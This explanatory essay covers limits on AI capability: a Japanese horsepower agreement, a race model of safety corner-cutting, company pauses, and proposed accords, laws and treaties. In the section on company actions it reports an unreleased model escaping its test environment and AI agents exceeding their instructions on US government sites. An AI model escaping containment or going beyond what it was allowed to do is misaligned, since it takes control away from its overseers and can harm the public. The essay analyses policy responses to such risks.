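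The allegation in the lawsuit does not prove anything about Figure's robots. But we would expect safety problems with humanoids in particular, because investors are in a hurry and ISO has not finished its standard for robots that balance. Lawsuits like this one are also a safeguard, since an engineer who believes an employer is ignoring a hazard can go to court.

### Japan's 280-horsepower agreement

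Companies sometimes limit the power of their products when no law requires it. In 1988, road deaths in Japan exceeded 10,000 for the first time in over a decade, while carmakers were competing to sell ever more powerful sports cars. Under pressure from the Ministry of Transport, the members of the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association agreed in 1989 that no car they sold in Japan would have more than 280 metric horsepower (206 kilowatts).

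Several conditions favored the agreement. There were few companies, they all dealt with the same ministry, and anybody could check the figure in a brochure. Drivers also gave up little, because the speed limit on expressways was 100 km/h and carmakers already fitted devices that limited their cars to about 180 km/h.

For 15 years, no Japanese carmaker advertised a car for the home market above the 280-horsepower limit, but some of their engines could produce more. Nissan sold its twin-turbocharged Z sports car with 280 horsepower in Japan and 300 in the United States, and the American version of Toyota's Supra had 320. Nissan still officially rated later Skyline GT-Rs at 280, but owners who tested them often measured well over 300. Tuning shops could get far more out of the same engines.

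The agreement also left out *torque*, the turning force that makes a car accelerate hard at low engine speeds. Between 1989 and 1999, the GT-R's official torque rose from 353 to 392 newton-meters while its official power stayed the same. An AI company could respond similarly to a limit on pretraining loss by getting more capability from reinforcement learning.

In 2004, the association told the government it was dropping the limit. By then, annual road deaths had fallen to about 7,400, and the association said it had found no link between engine power and fatal accidents. Foreign carmakers had never joined the agreement, so a Japanese customer who wanted 400 horsepower could buy a German car. Honda brought out a 300-horsepower Legend that October.

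We can't tell whether the agreement saved any lives. Deaths kept rising until 1992 and then fell, but better seat belt use, emergency care and car design could explain the fall. The agreement is also mixed evidence on whether rivals can keep a promise. The carmakers kept to the limit on paper for 15 years, but exceeded it in practice whenever a car could perform better than its stated figure implied. A similar agreement still limits Japan's smallest class of car to 64 horsepower. Foreign carmakers hardly compete in that class, which may be why that agreement has lasted.

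### A race in which caution costs you the lead

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman made a mathematical model of this kind of pressure in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams are racing to build the first transformative AI. Team $i$ has a capability $c_i$, which it can't change, and chooses a level of safety $s_i$ between 0 and 1. Safety takes effort away from the race, so its score is

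$$\text{score}_i = c_i - s_i.$$

The team with the highest score wins and builds its AI, which causes a catastrophe with probability $1-s_i$. Each team values its own safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at $1-e$, and a catastrophe at 0, where $e$ is the *enmity* between the teams. When $e=1$, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a catastrophe.

Suppose that team A has a capability of 0.7 and team B has 0.6, that both know this, and that $e=1$. If both choose full safety, the scores are −0.3 and −0.4, and A wins without any risk. But B could win by lowering its safety to just under 0.9. A would then have to lower its own safety to stay ahead, and B would undercut it again, until B's safety reached zero. B's score is then 0.6, and A wins with a safety level just under 0.1. A wins in both cases, but the undercutting raises the chance of catastrophe from 0% to about 90%.

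For other levels of enmity, let $\Delta$ be A's lead. B can overtake by choosing a safety level just under $s_A-\Delta$, which is then roughly its expected payoff. If it lets A win, it expects $(1-e)s_A$. B therefore overtakes whenever

$$s_A-\Delta > (1-e)\,s_A \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad s_A > \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

A can afford a safety level of at most $\Delta/e$, which gives these chances of catastrophe:

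| A's lead | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

A narrow lead is dangerous only when developers badly want to beat each other. Those that would be nearly as happy to see a rival succeed have little reason to cut corners.

Armstrong and colleagues found that adding teams can make the race more dangerous, because the best two are then likely to be closer together. They also report that information can increase the danger. If every capability between 0 and 1 is equally likely and enmity is 1, the average chance of catastrophe works out as follows:

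| Number of teams | Teams know nobody's capability, not even their own | Each team knows only its own | Everybody knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this version, the risk rises when teams learn their own position. Telling their rivals as well makes no difference on average, and with two teams and an enmity of 0.5, it lowers the risk from 56% to 42%. So the result isn't a strong argument against OpenAI and Anthropic publishing their loss curves, especially if rivals need that information to agree on a limit.

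The model also shows how a binding rule could reduce the risk. If a regulator required a safety level of at least 0.8 from both teams in the first example, B could go no lower than 0.8, and A could still win with just under 0.9. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 90% to 10%. Machinery law does roughly the same for robot makers. A company can be careful without losing its place in the market because its competitors have to be careful too.

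Competition between AI companies is less stark than the model of a single race for one prize. Companies release one system after another, and customers may prefer a safer product. But the model does explain why a company could sincerely want a limit and still refuse to adopt it alone.

### What AI companies have promised and done

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind what its models' abilities required. In February 2026, it replaced that promise with a weaker one. According to *TIME*, the company would now consider a delay only if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan told the magazine that it didn't make sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while competitors pressed ahead.

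OpenAI had put a similar exception in writing in April 2025. Its Preparedness Framework allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions are sensible, but if two companies each have such a clause, one careless release by a third can lead both to loosen their rules.

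OpenAI nevertheless paused frontier training in the summer of 2026 after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment, according to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. In September, Sam Altman told staff about a possible voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

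OpenAI then paused again, alone. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the company announced the pause within hours of disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. In one case, agents posted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet without being told to. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause from September 20 to October 1 and says a research model's limited access to the internet triggered it.

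During the pause, OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that the company's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar". In the same week, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

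But the pause applied only to training and didn't stop companies from selling products. On September 29, while the pause was still in force, OpenAI presented many new products at its developer conference, including a more independent personal assistant (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

Anthropic followed on November 30, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for new laws and described steps that Anthropic was taking without waiting for them. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, summarizes the two most concrete steps. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. It would also try a 14-day *waiting period* after training any model that advances the frontier, during which it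 would not use that model in research meant to make later models more capable.

Unlike OpenAI's pauses, the delay was not forced by an incident. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay also went beyond what Anthropic's weakened policy required. Both companies have accepted delays of weeks, but neither has promised to stay below a fixed level of capability while the other continues to advance.

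### How much time a delay buys

The AI Futures Project used its forecasting model to estimate what these steps would achieve. Lifland gives the median results:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

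The estimates for the longer waiting period assume that it begins in January 2027 and covers every improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. The six-week delay in pretraining looks much weaker. It postpones dangerous capabilities by an estimated median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because research continues during the delay, so the company can start the later run with better methods. The estimate measures only time, and six weeks of security work could matter more than those two or three days if thieves would otherwise have stolen the model.

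A waiting period can do more because it slows the process by which AI improves AI, and does so again with every new model. Suppose that each new model makes research $a$ times as fast as the last one did. If the company has to keep using the old model for $W$ days, it makes progress that would have taken the new model only $W/a$ days, so it loses

$$W\left(1-\frac{1}{a}\right)$$

days. With a 14-day wait and $a=1.2$, the loss is 2.3 days per model, or 14 days over six models. If each new model doubled the speed of research, the loss would be 42 days. The waiting period therefore costs more time when AI is improving itself quickly, which is also when people would most want the time.

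The mathematician Olle Häggström finds Anthropic's pacing hopelessly inadequate. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) assumes that six more generations of Claude would bring the world to the point of no return and that all progress stops during each 14-day waiting period. The total gain is then 84 days, which he calls optimistic. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85 instead of stopping.

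In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to work on alignment. By Lifland's estimates, even a 90-day waiting period would provide only a few months of that extra time. The rest would have to come from the other parts of Amodei's plan.

### Three ways to make a limit binding

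The weakest of the current options, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is already in force. Six companies signed it on September 29, 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: controls inside the company, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. President Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei, who signed it for Anthropic, told reporters that it was only a start, according to Basu.

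In December, the companies agreed on deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company has to form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards are due a month later. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the pledges remain voluntary.

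The accord does not cap a model's capabilities. Auditors can only check whether a company's controls work as intended, whatever level of capability those controls are meant to handle. This is like a factory agreeing to have its robots' safety system inspected without agreeing to a limit on their force. Still, any stricter rule would need auditors, so the accord may be more useful as a foundation for such a rule than as a limit.

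Amodei would go further and make some restrictions law. The proposed law rests on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies with roughly an employee's access, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control over the pace of frontier development as a whole. The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. The government could also block a model's release, training or internal use if it posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

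Lifland supports that power but doubts that officials could use it without making contested judgment calls, because nobody yet knows how to measure the risk precisely. Amodei wants a well-defined procedure to prevent arbitrary decisions. A procedure can make a decision fair and open to appeal, but officials would still lack a measurement like the one a machinery inspector gets from a force gauge.

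In passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei argues that states should mostly be free to impose rules stricter than the law's, and that complying with the law should not shield a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees, and adds that liability alone isn't enough because the incentives don't line up. Robot makers are in a similar position, since a CE mark doesn't stop an injured worker from suing.

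A law also solves an antitrust problem that the companies can't solve by themselves. Competitors who agree to hold back their products may be acting illegally, however good their reasons. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need the government's support. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* likewise calls for both joint action by the companies and government measures that change their incentives. OpenAI hadn't published its detailed proposals for pacing by then, though Altman and Brockman later called for limits on superintelligence relative to people.

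The strictest option is a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI, drafts one that the United States and China would lead. The treaty would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations, a hundredth of California's reporting threshold, and require approval for runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$. It would also restrict research that could make AI more capable without more computing power, since better methods would otherwise make the cap less effective.

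Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a facility that inspectors could monitor. That threshold sounds absurdly low until we work out what a smaller cluster could do. At 40% of top speed, 16 H100s perform $6.4\times10^{15}$ operations per second, so reaching the banned level would take

$$\frac{10^{24}}{6.4\times10^{15}}\approx 1.6\times10^{8}\text{ seconds},$$

or about five years. A cheat would have to hide many such clusters and link them together, which gives inspectors more chances to notice.

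| Route | What it would restrict | Who would enforce it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | No level of capability; it requires checks on safety controls | The companies, their boards and auditors they hire | Voluntary |
| Amodei's law | Use of new models in AI research for 60 to 90 days; training or release that a regulator blocks | A US agency | Doesn't bind developers abroad |
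| MIRI's treaty | Large training runs and some research | Governments, through inspections of chips | Needs the United States and China to agree |

### Verification and China

Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about whether an American law could be enough. Lifland expects making superintelligent AI safe with high confidence to take many years of slower progress. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so if only American companies slowed down, China would catch up before the safety work was finished. The AI Futures Project would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, the project would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

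Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But Amodei also argues that American companies have enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and that the United States has other ways to slow China down. Mowshowitz agrees on both points and mentions three bills that Amodei supports, including one on chip security. If export controls lengthen the American lead, they also give American companies more time to work on safety.

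The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk. Condon reports that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety. Amodei says the White House took steps toward a hotline for reporting incidents. But Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was far ahead of China and intended to stay there.

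Neither side would accept a limit without a way to check the other's compliance. An EU inspector can test a robot arm without trusting its manufacturer, but an AI model sits on private computers, and its developer can change it overnight. Chips are easier to check, and Amodei's embedded evaluators would check the rest. He compares them to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's own staff, and sees them as the key to verifying any promise to slow down. China would be unlikely to let American evaluators work inside its AI companies, and the United States would be unlikely to let in Chinese ones, so a treaty would probably have to rely more on checking chips and less on evaluators.

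### Leading by example or stopping alone

Anthropic's founders believed that a safety-minded company could lead others to act more responsibly, which Amodei calls a *race to the top*. When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few do, those companies "become much more interested". Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect.

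There is some evidence that competitors follow when one developer adopts a safety practice. Anthropic committed itself to embedded evaluators in September 2026, and the accord that its competitors signed later that month called for an outside auditor or evaluator. But the government and a series of frightening incidents also pushed developers in that direction, so we can't credit Anthropic's example alone. Competition also works best at spreading practices whose burden is small compared with the benefit of the staff they attract, and accepting an outside evaluator is much less of a burden than going a year without a new model.

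Amodei admits that leading the field also speeds it up. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic encourages others to race toward superintelligence while also encouraging them to be responsible. He thinks the "top" that Anthropic represents is far from safe. If he is right, the added responsibility does not make up for the faster race.

Häggström concludes that Anthropic should stop regardless of what its competitors do. He thinks a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to avoid or delay doing so. He supports a position called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). The essayist Scott Alexander argued against it in November 2026, and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, wrote replies.

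In the race model, a developer that stops alone can lower or raise the risk of catastrophe. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, with enmity 1. If the leader drops out, the new leader is 0.3 ahead instead of 0.1, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 90% to 70%. But if the third team has 0.59, the new lead is only 0.01 and the chance rises to 99%. The model also leaves out effects that may matter more. A government would find it hard to ignore a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars that shut down its research out of fear. But the company would lose its influence over how everybody else builds AI, and its researchers might move to a competitor.

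### The case against any cap

Some people oppose a cap even if the leading companies would accept it. One argument is that a cap restrains only those who obey it. If careful developers stop at a certain level and a careless one continues, the careless one will have the most capable system in the world. OpenAI describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may give defenders of computer systems an advantage over attackers. Defenders could lose that advantage if they have to wait while attackers' tools improve.

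A temporary cap could also make the race that follows it more dangerous, because other companies catch up while the leader waits at the limit. If the government then lifts the cap, the race resumes with the companies about even. In the race model, a lead close to zero combined with high enmity brings the chance of catastrophe close to 100%. This is a good argument against a cap with nothing to follow it, but a weaker one against a rule that lets a company pass the limit only after meeting a required level of safety, because that rule would still apply when the race resumed.

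A cap could also delay cures for disease. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a great many people would die because of a one-year delay. Opponents can fairly ask supporters of a cap to count those deaths, and supporters can ask how many people would die in a catastrophe.

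The fear of losing to China is strongest as an argument against a long halt by the United States alone, and much weaker against the measures that Anthropic has adopted. By Lifland's estimates, the 14-day waiting period delays automated AI research by about two weeks. It is hard to argue that such a delay is long enough to give China the lead but too short to make anyone safer.
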